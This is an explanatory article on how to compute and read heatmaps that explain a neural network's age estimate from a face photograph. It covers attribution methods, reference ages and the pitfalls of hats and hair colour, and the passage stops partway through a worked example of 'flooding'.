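# Explaining age estimates from face images: which facial regions drive the predicted age, and how to tell when a hat or hair colour does

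## How a network estimates age from a face, and what there is to explain

Facial age estimation means estimating a person's age from a picture of their face, without identifying them. An age estimator is a model that takes a face image and returns an age in years, or probabilities over ages or age groups. Its most visible use today is online. According to *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026), a growing set of laws requires online services to know roughly how old their users are, and regulators no longer accept a typed-in date of birth. People turned away by such a check have good reason to want to know whether their face or their hat caused the result, so *Facial Age Estimation* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) treats explainability as a requirement alongside accuracy.

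Early systems needed less explanation because they measured features that an engineer had chosen in advance, such as wrinkle density, skin texture and facial geometry, and passed the measurements to a standard classifier. A neural network computes an age from the pixels through many layers of simple arithmetic, each working on the output of the one before. During training, an algorithm compares that age with the label on the photograph and adjusts the weights in the layers to reduce the error. Nobody specifies which features the network should use. Neural networks are much more accurate than the early systems, but they are what Guest and colleagues call a "black box".

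### Three forms of output

Most age estimators output a single number, including seven of the ten open-source models that Ganel, Mazuz and colleagues (2026) tested in *A new framework for facial age estimation in humans and AIs*. Training penalises the gap between that number and the labelled age, often in proportion to its square. An explanation therefore has to show how much each part of the image raises or lowers the predicted age.

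Other models sort faces into age groups, say 20–29 and 30–39, and return a probability for each. Foitos, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) note in *Disentangling Model and Human Data Uncertainty in Apparent Facial Age Estimation* that these probabilities also serve as a measure of uncertainty. Explanations are harder to interpret for these models because a group has neighbours on both sides. If a feature lowers the score for "40–49", we can't tell from the score alone whether the face looks too young or too old for that group.

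A third design combines the two. The network assigns a probability p(k) to every age k, for instance to each year from 0 to 100, and the estimate is the average of the ages weighted by their probabilities:

estimate = Σ k · p(k)

DEX, one of the ten models in the test, estimates age by averaging the possible ages, weighted by their probabilities. If it puts half the probability on 30 and half on 40, the estimate is 35, even though it gave 35 no probability. Suppose instead that a beard moves probability from 35 equally to 30 and 40. The estimate stays at 35, so an explanation of the average would attribute no effect to the beard, while an explanation of the probability of 35 would show it as strong evidence against that age.

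Age checks often need to establish only whether a person is over a threshold, such as 18. A program can decide this directly, or it can estimate the person's age and compare it with the threshold, as Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, the report of the main public test of such software. According to Rijo, five of the six developers in the first round of that test used the second method. Explaining why a check turned somebody away therefore usually means explaining the estimated age.

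### True age and apparent age

A training photograph can be labelled with the person's true age or apparent age. True age, or chronological age, is the time since birth. Apparent age is how old the person looks, which researchers measure by asking people. The APPA-REAL collection has both for 7,591 photographs. In their study, Foitos and colleagues describe each apparent age in the collection as the mean of about 38 people's guesses. Guesses for the same face vary a good deal, and the models in that study estimate a typical standard deviation of about 4.2 years.

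Whether an estimate counts as a mistake depends on whether the labels record true age or apparent age. A man of 35 with grey hair might look 42 to most people. Adding years for his hair is right if the network estimates apparent age but wrong if it estimates true age, even though adding years for grey hair improves estimates of true age on most other faces. Even for true age, an estimate that is too high may be informative. Ganel and colleagues cite a study of identical twins in which differences in how old the twins looked were associated with biological markers of ageing, including mortality.

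### Attributions, heatmaps and cues

An attribution is a score for each pixel or region that measures how much it contributed to one prediction. One common way to compute the scores is to pass the prediction backwards through the network's layers. The scores can be drawn over the photograph as a heatmap. Here, red marks areas that raise the predicted age and blue marks areas that lower it. A cue is anything visible in the picture that changes the model's estimate.

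A heatmap shows which regions of a face image influenced the predicted age, but it doesn't identify the cue within each region. Red on the forehead could come from a wrinkle, a grey fringe or the shadow of a hat brim, and a person has to decide which. Guest and colleagues make the related criticism that, for images, explanations of this type may not correspond to concepts a person can describe. Much of the difficulty in explaining age estimates is in working out the cue from the region, and it helps to sort the possible cues beforehand.

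*Signs of ageing* are changes in the face itself. In children they are mainly changes of shape, because parts of the skull grow at different rates. In adults most of them appear in the skin, as wrinkles, eye bags, heavier eyelids, age spots and sagging. The relative size of the ears and nose becomes informative in old age. Ganel and colleagues mention earlier suggestions that wrinkling around the eyes is the most informative cue, so a heatmap with red around the eyes is at least plausible, though smiling also makes wrinkles there.

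*Changeable correlates* are features that vary with age across the population but that a person can quickly alter. Grey hair is the clearest example. Facial hair and hairstyle are others, and glasses probably are too. The effect of these features can differ between models. In the tests that Rijo summarises, glasses raised the error for some programs and lowered it for others.

*Accidents of the photograph* are hats, clothing, the background, the light and the camera. They have nothing to do with ageing, though they may correlate with age in a particular collection of pictures. Guest and colleagues list hats and other clothing among the things that can mislead both the older classifiers and neural networks. Some designs let the network use clothing. The two versions of MiVOLO, which did well in Ganel and colleagues' test, have one input stream for the face and another for the body.

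These distinctions are not sharp. A hat also hides the hair, so removing the hat may change the estimate by revealing what was underneath.

A confound is a feature that varies with age in the data, so its effect is hard to separate from that of ageing. Grey hair is a confound because people with grey hair tend to have wrinkles too. A spurious cue is something, such as a hat, that correlated with age in the training photographs but is not a sign of ageing.

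### Why web photographs mix the cues

Six of the ten models tested by Ganel and colleagues were trained at least partly on IMDb-Wiki, a collection of roughly half a million faces from the web. Foitos and colleagues note that it contains mostly white celebrities between 20 and 40. Each picture is labelled only with an age. The label does not separate the pixels that have to do with ageing from everything else in the frame.

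Suppose the sixty-year-olds in the training collection wear hats more often than the thirty-year-olds. Training will then favour weights that add a few years for a hat, because they reduce the average error. Adding more photographs of the same sort does not fix this. Testing on held-out photographs from the same collection does not reveal it either, because hats are correlated with age there too and contribute to the model's good score. A model can therefore have a low error while relying on a spurious cue, which is a large part of the reason for examining how it makes its estimates.

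Official photographs are cleaner in this respect. NIST (2026), the US standards institute that runs the public test, describes one of its four sets as immigration office portraits with a uniform background and no glasses. Another set contains border webcam pictures with poor light and turned heads. NIST also bought part of a series by the artist Noah Kalina, who has photographed himself nearly every day since 2000 with the same two-handed grip, while his hairstyle, lighting and background changed. A face does not age noticeably overnight, so the daily variation in the estimates must come from something else. Rijo gives its standard deviation as more than two years even for the steadiest program. However, the series cannot separate the effect of hair from that of lighting.

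### How accurate the estimates are

Age estimates are usually judged by their mean absolute error (MAE), the average gap in years between estimated and true age. Hanaoka and colleagues report that the best MAE on one set of visa photographs fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in 2024. Later submissions have had smaller errors. Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut* reports that in NIST's February 2026 results, a program from the company ROC had the smallest errors of any submission for South Asian women (2.5 years), West African men (2.5) and West African women (2.9). Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that in the May results, errors fell again and gaps between demographic groups narrowed among the newest programs.

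The figure can drop below two years under favourable conditions. In Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*, the head of the vendor Yoti quoted a NIST result of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30 in higher-resolution mugshots. Two to three years is a fair working figure for the best commercial programs on official photographs, but Hanaoka and colleagues warn that it changes with sex, region of birth, image quality and age itself, and that no program is best in every case.

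Research models can be much less accurate than commercial programs. The best one in the study by Foitos and colleagues, which learned apparent age from about 4,100 photographs, had an MAE of 8.0 years, and its error roughly doubled on a different collection. This difference matters because NIST tests the commercial programs from the outside, but passing a prediction backwards through a network to make a heatmap requires access to the network itself. A heatmap from a research model may not apply to the software that checks ages online.

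### Error, bias and the pull towards the middle

Signed bias, the average of estimate minus true age, shows whether estimates are too high or too low on average, which MAE does not. If an estimator is four years too high on one face and four years too low on another, its MAE is 4 and its bias is 0. If it is four years too low on both, its MAE is still 4 but its bias is −4.

Ganel and colleagues compared ten models with thirty students on 240 photographs of white adults aged 20 to 79, all with neutral expressions. They object to MAE because a large bias inflates it, and they replace it with the average distance of the estimates from the mean estimate for each face. By this measure the models had smaller absolute errors than the students overall, but larger ones for faces in their seventies. However, the measure captures how closely the ten models agree, and models that share much of their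 training data might agree for that reason alone.

On bias the models came out worse. They underestimated middle-aged and older faces more than the students did, with the widest gap for people in their seventies. The averages hide large differences between models, as four of the ten show:

| Model | Bias, ages 20–39 | Bias, ages 40–59 | Bias, ages 60–79 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiVOLO v2 | +1.7 | +1.3 | −1.4 |
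| DEX | −0.9 | −3.0 | −7.6 |
| DeepFace | +4.4 | −7.0 | −21.0 |
| FaceAge | +6.4 | +5.2 | +1.3 |

DeepFace's MAE for the oldest group is also 21.0 years, so it must have underestimated the age of practically every face in that group. The average shortfall for the oldest group is about 5.7 years across all ten models, but about 4.0 without DeepFace. The gap between people and machines therefore depends a good deal on which models are compared.

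People show the same pattern. They tend to see young adults as about four years older than they are and old adults as about five years younger. Ganel and colleagues attribute it in both cases to regression towards the mean, in which uncertain judgements move towards the average of the ages one expects. Suppose a network is given a blurred face that could belong to someone of 50 or someone of 80, and its training set holds three such people of 50 for every one of 80. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is (3 × 50 + 80) / 4 = 57.5. This is the best estimate the training data allow, yet it makes the eighty-year-old more than twenty years too young. FaceAge fits this account. Its developers trained it largely on people aged 60 and over, and its estimates are nearly right for old faces and too high for young ones, so they apparently move towards the middle of the ages in the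 training photographs.

Anyone explaining a single estimate has to allow for this pull. Suppose DEX puts a woman of 70 at 62. Its estimates for her age group are about seven and a half years too low on average, so 62 is close to what it returns for an ordinary face of 70. Nothing particular to her photograph needs explaining, although the heatmap will always show some blue that could be mistaken for the reason she looks eight years younger. An estimate of exactly 70 would have no error, but it would be unusual because it is several years higher than DEX's estimates for her peers. In that case it is worth asking whether the eyes, the hair or a hat made the difference.

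## Computing a heatmap for a predicted age

The importance of a feature such as the hairline to an age estimate can be measured as sensitivity or contribution. Sensitivity is how much the estimate would change if the feature changed a little. Contribution is how many of the estimated years came from the feature as it appears in this photograph. Heatmaps of the two look alike, so a small invented example helps to distinguish them.

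Suppose the last layer of an age estimator adds up three hidden features, which are numbers that earlier layers compute from the pixels. Each feature has an activation (how strongly it is present in the photograph) and an output weight, in years per unit of activation. Multiplying the two gives the feature's score.

| Hidden feature | Activation | Output weight | Score in years |
|---|---|---|---|
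| Eye wrinkles | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Pale hairline | 1 | 15 | 15 |
| Smooth cheeks | 1 | −5 | −5 |

The scores are contributions, and they add up to an estimate of 50. The sensitivities are the weights, which stay the same for every photograph. On a face with no wrinkles, the wrinkle feature would still have a sensitivity of 20, but its contribution would be zero. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) makes the same distinction for any linear model, where contribution is the input times its weight and sensitivity analysis uses only the weight, squared or as an absolute value. In *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017) use sensitivity to address "what makes this image more/less a car?" and contribution to address what makes it a car.

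Another advantage of contributions is that they can keep the unit of the prediction, so a region of the face can be assigned a number of years (Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues, 2021, *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*). This requires conservation, meaning that the scores add up to the quantity being explained.

A real network has many layers between the pixels and its last features, and those features don't come with labels such as "wrinkles" or "hairline". Heatmap methods differ in how they connect the estimated age to the pixels.

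### Covering and removing regions

The simplest method is to cover part of the photograph and run the estimator again. If f(x) is the estimate for photograph x, then

score of a region = f(x) − f(x with the region covered)

A region is red if covering it lowers the predicted age. Sliding a small square across the picture gives a full heatmap, called an occlusion map. In *Canonical Saliency Maps*, John, Balasubramanian and Jawahar (2021) compared several kinds of heatmap on a face recognition network. They found occlusion maps the most informative, so they based their own method for face models on them. They measured the drop in the network's confidence in a class, but for an estimator that returns a number, the drop in predicted age works as well.

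Occlusion is slow because the network must run again for each position of the square. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) timed 13 methods on eight networks that classify everyday objects. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image on average, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 seconds for most gradient methods.

The age estimator may also respond to the cover itself. John and colleagues set the covered pixels to zero, which usually makes them black. The estimator may process a black square over white hair as dark hair, in which case the drop in the estimate partly measures the effect of darkening the hair. The size of the square also affects the heatmap, because a small square leaves most of a hat in view, while a large one covers the forehead along with the hat.

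When cues overlap, the scores from covering one region at a time also do not add up to the effect of covering the regions together. Suppose an estimator predicts an age of 60 for a face with grey hair and wrinkles, 55 with the hair covered, 50 with the wrinkles covered and 40 with both covered. Hair then scores 5 years and wrinkles 10, a total of 15, but covering both lowers the estimate by 20.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, solve this by averaging over the orders in which the regions could appear. Starting from 40, hair adds 10 years if it appears first and 5 if it appears after the wrinkles, so its Shapley value is 7.5. The wrinkles add 15 or 10, which gives 12.5, and the two values add up to 20. For N regions, the value of region i is

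R(i) = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! · [f(S and i) − f(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other regions, |S| is the number of regions in S, and f(S) is the estimate with only S visible. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the fraction as the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i in a random order. They also restate the classic result that no other scheme satisfies four conditions at once: the scores add up, interchangeable regions get equal scores, a region with no effect gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores.

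Calculating exact Shapley values for N regions of a face takes 2^N runs of the model. Ten regions need 1,024 runs and twenty need more than a million, so calculating exact values for single pixels is impractical. Programs instead approximate the values by sampling random orders for uncovering the regions, or by using KernelSHAP, which fits a weighted linear regression to the model's age estimates for partly covered pictures.

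One also has to decide what it means for a region to be absent, and more computing doesn't settle that. The region can be filled with fixed content, randomly chosen content, or content that is plausible given the rest of the picture. Sarpong and Commey note that random and plausible filling agree only if the features are statistically independent. Hair colour and wrinkles are not independent, so putting a random person's hair on a wrinkled face produces faces that were rare in the estimator's training data, and its age estimates for them count towards the score.

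### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs. The gradient of the estimate is a list of slopes, one for each pixel value, stating how fast the age would rise if that value rose slightly. One backward pass through the network gives all of them. The oldest kind of heatmap, a saliency map, shows the size of each slope:

score of pixel i = |∂f/∂x(i)|

This measures sensitivity, so it doesn't show which pixels made up the 50 years, and without the sign it doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the age. John and colleagues also found that the maps are scattered on faces, which makes them hard to use. SmoothGrad makes the maps steadier by averaging the gradients of many copies of the photograph with random noise added. In the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, a measure of how much the map changes when the image changes slightly fell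 from 0.77 to 0.24 with SmoothGrad on a standard convolutional network.

Multiplying each slope, which measures sensitivity, by the pixel's value gives one measure of how much that pixel contributes to the predicted age. Montavon and colleagues show that these products add up exactly to the output for networks that have no biases (constants added inside the network) and use only ReLU units, which turn negative numbers into zero. In other networks, the sum can differ from the output.

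Integrated gradients repair the sum by starting from a baseline image x′, often plain black, and blending it step by step into the photograph. The program takes the gradient at each step, averages the gradients, and multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between the photograph and the baseline:

R(i) = (x(i) − x′(i)) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x(i) at [x′ + t(x − x′)] dt

The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). If the estimator returns 30 for a black image and 50 for the photograph, they sum to 20 years. Computing the gradients repeatedly increased the time to about half a second per image in the benchmark.

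The choice of baseline strongly affects the scores for hair and hats. Any pixel that equals the baseline scores zero because its difference from the baseline is zero. With a black baseline, jet-black hair can't receive any years, however much the network relies on it, and a white baseline does the same to a white hat. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two inputs. For f = x₁ · x₂ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the output equally between x₁ and x₂, but a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to x₂. Both attributions are correct for their baselines. Letzgus and colleagues add that the blend covers only a small part of the possible inputs and may miss something important to the estimate.

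### Class activation maps

Grad-CAM works on a layer deep inside the network. A convolutional network slides small filters over the picture, and its last convolutional layer holds a stack of coarse maps, each with high values where a certain pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights every map by how strongly the output responds to it on average, adds the maps up and keeps the positive part:

heatmap = ReLU( Σ α(k) · A(k) )

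Here A(k) is the k-th map and α(k) is the gradient of the output with respect to that map, averaged over all positions. The program then enlarges the result to the size of the photograph. This took 0.03 seconds in the benchmark.

The enlarged map looks finer than it is. Before enlargement it often has only 7 × 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 × 32 pixels of a 224 × 224 input. In a tight face crop, one cell can easily contain both the brim of a hat and the hairline below it, so Grad-CAM is poor at telling them apart. The ReLU also removes everything that lowers the predicted age, so the map has no blue areas. Leaving out the ReLU keeps these negative scores, but the scores still don't add up to the estimate.

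A further problem with face models is that Grad-CAM and its relatives mostly highlight a large area in the centre of the face, as John and colleagues found. A red patch over a car in a street picture is informative, but a face crop always has a face in the middle, so a red patch there adds very little information.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the estimate and passes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced it as a set of constraints that several formulas can satisfy. The basic rule shares out the score R(k) of a unit k among the units j that feed into it, in proportion to what each one supplied:

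R(j) = Σₖ z(j,k) / z(k) · R(k)

Here z(j,k) is the activation of j times the weight from j to k, and z(k) is the sum of z(j,k) over all inputs j of k.

In the example, the rule first splits the 50 years into 40 for eye wrinkles, 15 for the pale hairline and −5 for smooth cheeks. Suppose 0.6 of the hairline feature's activation of 1 came from a pale hat and 0.4 from the forehead. The hat pixels receive 0.6 / 1 × 15 = 9 years and the forehead pixels 0.4 / 1 × 15 = 6. In a real network, the same step repeats through every layer, and each pixel receives a share from every feature it fed into.

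Each unit passes on exactly what it received, so the total is the same in every layer and the pixel scores add up to the predicted age of 50. These scores explain the full difference between 50 and a starting point of zero, but one can also explain only the difference from a closer age, such as 40.

Conservation alone doesn't make an explanation sensible. Bach and colleagues give the counterexample of a rule that divides the output in proportion to the size of each contribution, ignoring its sign. For the three features, this rule would give 33.3, 12.5 and 4.2 years. These add up to 50, but the rule treats smooth cheeks as a sign of age.

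The basic rule has a practical weakness when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a unit with a score of 15 years received 5.1 from one input and −5.0 from another, its total is 0.1, and the rule hands out 765 years and −750 years. The epsilon rule prevents this by adding a small number ε to the total, with the same sign:

R(j) = Σₖ z(j,k) / (z(k) ± ε) · R(k)

Adding ε = 0.01 gives the hat 8.91 years and the forehead 5.94, so 0.15 of the 15 years is lost. If the total includes the bias terms, their share is also lost, because a constant has no pixels to which its share can be assigned. Letzgus and colleagues left the biases out for this reason.

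The alpha-beta rule treats positive and negative inputs separately:

R(j) = Σₖ [ α · z⁺(j,k) / z⁺(k) − β · z⁻(j,k) / z⁻(k) ] · R(k), with α − β = 1

The plus and minus signs mark the positive and negative parts. Some papers, including Bach and colleagues', write the rule with α + β = 1, so their β of −1 is a β of 1 here. The rules give different results if the hairline feature instead receives 0.9 from the hat, 0.6 from the forehead and −0.5 from dark eyebrows, which again sum to 1.

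| Rule | Hat | Forehead | Eyebrows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, with ε close to 0 | 13.5 | 9 | −7.5 | 15 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 15 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 18 | 12 | −15 | 15 |

In every row, the contributions add up to 15 years and the hat gets one and a half times as much as the forehead. But the hat's contribution ranges from 9 to 18 years, so a statement such as "the hat added nine years" means little without the rule that produced it.

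In practice, people mix the rules. They use the epsilon rule in the dense layers near the output, where every unit takes input from all the units in the previous layer, and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers below. *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification* (Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues, 2017) does this for networks that sort faces into eight age groups, with ε = 0.01 and, in the notation used here, α = 2 and β = 1. Letzgus and colleagues used α = 1 and β = 0 for a network that estimates age in years and consists of a convolutional network (VGG-16) followed by two dense layers. Montavon and colleagues report that α = 2 and β = 1 worked well on a fairly shallow network, while α = 1 and β = 0 was more stable on a deeper one.

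With α = 1 and β = 0, a convolutional unit passes none of its score to inputs that lowered its activation, and the scores it passes to other inputs keep its sign. Negative scores, shown in blue, can therefore only originate in the dense layers. Researchers disagree about how well the resulting heatmap reflects the model.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) cites earlier work that recommends the mixture as "best practice" for deep convolutional networks. It also describes an optional flat rule for the lowest layers, which divides each score equally among a unit's inputs and so determines how fine the heatmap looks. A newer alternative, the gamma rule, replaces each weight w with w + γw⁺, which favours positive weights without discarding negative ones. Letzgus and colleagues note that γ = 0 usually gives noisy maps and larger values bring the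 scores closer to Shapley values.

LRP needs only one forward and one backward pass, but it needs full access to the network and a suitable rule for every type of layer.

### Vision transformers

Suitable rules are now urgently needed because newer age estimators, such as MiVOLO, are often vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the photograph into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers. In its attention layers, each patch takes in a weighted mixture of the content of other patches, with weights computed from the patches themselves. The basic LRP rule assumes fixed weights, but in attention both the weights and the content depend on the photograph, so it isn't obvious how to divide the predicted years between them.

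AttnLRP, a widely used extension, gives half the score to the attention weights and half to the content, and uses a linear approximation for the step that computes the weights. Another variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends the whole score through the content. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the output the pixel scores add up to, and found 0.29 with the AttnLRP treatment and 0.82 with CP-LRP. At those rates, the scores for an estimate of 50 would add up to about 15 years or 41 years, though the measurements come from object classifiers and could differ for ages. The AttnLRP treatment was better at locating the object on a standard transformer, so a map that points to the right place may still give the wrong number of years. CP-LRP misses any effect a hat has by making the network attend more to the hairline.

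Many recent transformers also merge neighbouring patches as they process the image, or restrict attention to small windows. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues applied AttnLRP to five such networks without adding new rules, and the total score either collapsed to zero or grew several times too large. The maps still looked reasonable, because scores that add up to zero still have a highest point. To fix this, they sort every operation in the network into one of four types, each with its own rule for conserving the total score. With any method, printing the sum of the scores next to the estimate takes almost no effort and exposes an error that isn't visible in the heatmap.

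A transformer adds a code to each patch that records the patch's position in the picture. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) reports that passing scores through these codes too gives maps that cover whole objects, whereas the usual version highlights scattered patches. An age estimator could well use position, since aligned face crops always have the forehead near the top and the mouth near the bottom, but the published examples are of animals and other objects.

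Older heatmap methods work less consistently on transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers to trace which patches fed into the result. It ignores the output weights, so it can't distinguish what raises the predicted age from what lowers it, and it was applicable to only one of the seven transformers in the benchmark. Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the box around the object in 98% of images on a convolutional network, but in only 55% on one transformer with a less computationally demanding form of attention, where a random point would fall inside the box about 61% of the time. *HiLRP* attributes this failure to a missing feature map. The benchmark, which has the same lead author, found that the map was present but unusually flat. This explanation seems better supported because it rests on a direct check.

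### From scores to a picture

Several choices that have nothing to do with the attribution method also change what a reader sees.

The *face crop* determines which cues can appear. Letzgus and colleagues used centred faces of 200 × 200 pixels. If a crop ends at the eyebrows, no hat can show up in red, so the lack of red is not evidence that the model ignores hats. Some systems also average the estimates from several crops. Lapuschkin and colleagues scored their models on ten crops of each photograph, and a heatmap for one crop explains only one of the ten estimates in such an average.

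*Alignment* determines whether the same pixel position shows the same part of the face in two photographs. Rotating each face until it is level leaves the eyes at different heights in different pictures, while a fuller alignment moves the features towards fixed positions. John and colleagues go further and project the scores onto a standard frontal face. The photograph to be explained should be aligned in the same way as the training pictures, since otherwise the map explains the estimate for a kind of input the model was not trained on.

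A colour photograph has a value for each pixel in three *colour channels*, red, green and blue. The methods score each value separately, so the three scores need combining. Lapuschkin and colleagues add them, which preserves the total. For example, scores of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.3 sum to 0.1. Adding their absolute values instead would give 0.7, which would make the pixel look seven times as important and break conservation.

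The *colour scale* should have its neutral colour at zero. Some programs stretch the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scores of 40, 15 and −5 then become 1, 0.44 and 0, and the cheeks, which lowered the age, look as if they had no effect. The benchmark removed the signs before stretching, which is reasonable for comparing which regions different methods highlight but would erase the difference between red and blue in an age heatmap. Dividing by the largest score, as Bach and colleagues did in one experiment, keeps zero in place, but a map whose largest score is 2 years then looks as vivid as one whose largest is 40, so the strength of two maps can be compared only if they share a scale in years.

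Even with a good scale, viewers respond to the colour of each pixel rather than the total for a region. Suppose the hat's 9 years are spread over 3,000 pixels and the forehead's 6 years over 1,000. The forehead has 0.006 years per pixel and the hat 0.003, so the forehead looks twice as red although it contributed less. Summing the scores within each region corrects this, and Montavon and colleagues list such sums among the advantages of methods that conserve the output.

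### Choosing a method

Which methods you can use depends first on your access to the model. The times below are averages from the benchmark, and the LRP time is for AttnLRP on a single transformer.

| Method | Access needed | Time per image | Do the scores add up? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Estimates only | 11 s | No |
| Shapley values for regions | Estimates only | 2^N runs, or a sample | Yes |
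| Saliency map | Gradients | 0.03 s | No |
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 0.48 s | Yes, to the difference from the baseline |
| Grad-CAM | Gradients and one inner layer | 0.03 s | No |
| LRP | Every layer | 0.06 s | Nearly, depending on the rules |

A person turned away by a commercial age check can usually see only the result, so the only option is to cover regions of the image and rerun the check. Shapley values for five or six large regions, which take 32 or 64 runs, are feasible if the service returns an age. If it returns only "over 18" or "under 18", covering a region usually won't change the result.

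With full access to the model, the choice of method depends on the claim being made. Saying that a region contributed a certain number of years requires a method that conserves the output, and the baseline or rules should be reported with the number. LRP is the practical choice for a convolutional estimator such as VGG-16. For a transformer, integrated gradients are a sensible second method because they need no special rules for attention. If the two methods disagree about the hat, the years assigned to it are not yet worth reporting. Grad-CAM is adequate for the weaker claim that an estimator relies on the face and not the background, provided the crop is loose enough to include some background.

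Taking the hat off would be a large change to the picture, so neither a gradient nor a contribution shows whether the estimate would fall. A gradient describes only tiny changes, and a contribution describes the picture as it is. The hat contributes 9 years in the example, but the estimate without it would not necessarily be 41, because the hair underneath would come into view and have its own score.

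## Choosing the age to compare with

In the 50-year example, LRP assigned 40 years to eye wrinkles, 15 to a pale hairline and −5 to smooth cheeks. These scores explain why the estimate is 50 and not 0. Since the person is clearly not a newborn, it is usually more useful to know why the estimate is 50 and not 40. Here 40 is the reference age, the age with which the estimate is compared. The hairline can account for a larger share of this 10-year difference than of the full 50 years, even though the face and the model are the same.

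### Why a classifier has a natural comparison point

A classifier that sorts faces into "over 50" and "50 or under" has its decision boundary at a raw score of zero. The sign of the score determines the group, so explaining the score relative to zero explains the decision. An estimator that predicts age in years has no such boundary, and zero is only the bottom of its scale. Letzgus and colleagues conclude that the user has to supply a reference value as part of the question. They advise against applying explanation methods made for classifiers to regression models (models that predict a number) without adapting them.

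They illustrate this with an auction where two people bid 1,100 and 900 and the item sells for the higher bid. Compared with a price of zero, both bidders matter, because either alone would have raised the price far above that. The Shapley values are 650 for the first bidder and 450 for the second. If the seller would have refused anything under 1,000, only the extra 100 needs explaining, and the first bidder accounts for all of it. Similarly, either wrinkles or grey hair might be enough to raise an age estimate to 40, while only the wrinkles raise it further.

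Training a separate classifier for "over 40" and explaining its score doesn't solve the problem. Only the sign of the score determines the class, so scores of 10 and 1,000 both mean "over 40", and neither is a number of years.

*Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) shows how much the reference can matter. It uses a trained network that estimates the underlying global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, and the network returned 15.4°C for 2022. When the reference was a map of zeros, for which the network returns about 0°C, the scores were concentrated in a wide band around the equator. When the reference was the average map for 1850–1880, for which it returns 14.1°C, the scores were mostly over land and oceans in the middle latitudes. The Himalayas were among the most important regions only with the second reference. Integrated gradients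 and an approximation of Shapley values gave almost identical maps whenever the reference was the same, so here the choice of reference affected the scores far more than the choice between these two methods.

### Which age to choose

The best age to compare with depends on what the person wants to know. For somebody turned away by an age check, it is the threshold, such as 18. A researcher investigating an error might choose the true age, but for an older face the scores would mostly explain the model's general tendency to underestimate older people's ages. To find out whether something in the photograph raised or lowered the estimate, it makes more sense to compare the estimate with the model's average for people of the same age.

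A reference age close to the estimate usually gives a more specific explanation. Almost everything about an old face distinguishes it from a child's, but fewer features distinguish an 85-year-old's face from an 80-year-old's. The age difference to be divided among the scores is also smaller, so errors in the method matter more. If an estimate is 2 years above the reference and the scores add up to only 1 year, half of the difference is unexplained.

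### Why changing the last bias is not enough

With a reference age, the quantity to explain is

g(x) = f(x) − reference age

In the example, g(x) is 10 when the reference age is 40. The obvious way to make a network return g(x) is to subtract 40 from the bias of its last layer, but this barely changes the heatmap. If LRP treats the bias as an input, the three features keep their scores of 40, 15 and −5, and the bias gets −40, which is not assigned to any pixel. If LRP leaves the bias out, the scores shrink to 8, 3 and −1. These add up to 10, but they are the old scores divided by five, so the hairline still has 30% of the total.

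The hidden features don't separate what brings the estimate to 40 from what raises it from 40 to 50. Letzgus and colleagues propose two ways to separate them, which they call retraining and restructuring.

*Retraining* fits a new network to g(x) on photographs where g(x) lies within a chosen band. The training has to hold the last bias fixed, or the network could reach the right output by changing only that bias. Retraining works for any architecture but needs suitable training photographs and a new run for each reference age. More seriously, it produces a different model, which may use hats when the original did not, or the reverse.

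An experiment on molecules in the same study shows that this risk is real. Letzgus and colleagues trained a network to predict energies with a reference of zero, then retrained it with a more useful reference. The two versions had nearly equal average errors on ordinary inputs, at 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts. But when the researchers gave them an unusual input, a molecule with one bond stretched, the first version predicted an energy change of 1.45 electronvolts and the second predicted 2.46.

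*Restructuring* rewrites the network's last layers without training, so that its output is exactly f(x) minus the reference age for every photograph. It requires a ReLU layer followed by a linear output, which many image networks have. DEX turns its last scores into probabilities before averaging the ages, so restructuring doesn't apply to it directly. Letzgus and colleagues restructured their age estimator because retraining such a large network would have taken too long. They used the restructured network to make face heatmaps for reference ages of 10, 40 and 80.

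### Flooding the hidden features

Restructuring starts by choosing a reference activation for each hidden feature. Together, these activations must produce the reference age:

Σ ã(j) · w(j) = reference age

Here w(j) is the output weight of feature j and ã(j) is its reference activation. The explained score of the feature is (a(j) − ã(j)) · w(j), where a(j) is its actual activation. With three features and one equation, there are infinitely many solutions. One solution is to reduce every activation by the same percentage, which again gives the rescaled scores of 8, 3 and −1.

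Letzgus and colleagues instead subtract the same amount t from every activation and replace negative results with zero:

ã(j) = max(0, a(j) − t)

They call this "flooding". The part of each activation left to explain is t, or the whole activation if it is smaller than t. In the example the activations are 2, 1 and 1, and the weights are 20, 15 and −5. For a reference of 40, the equation is

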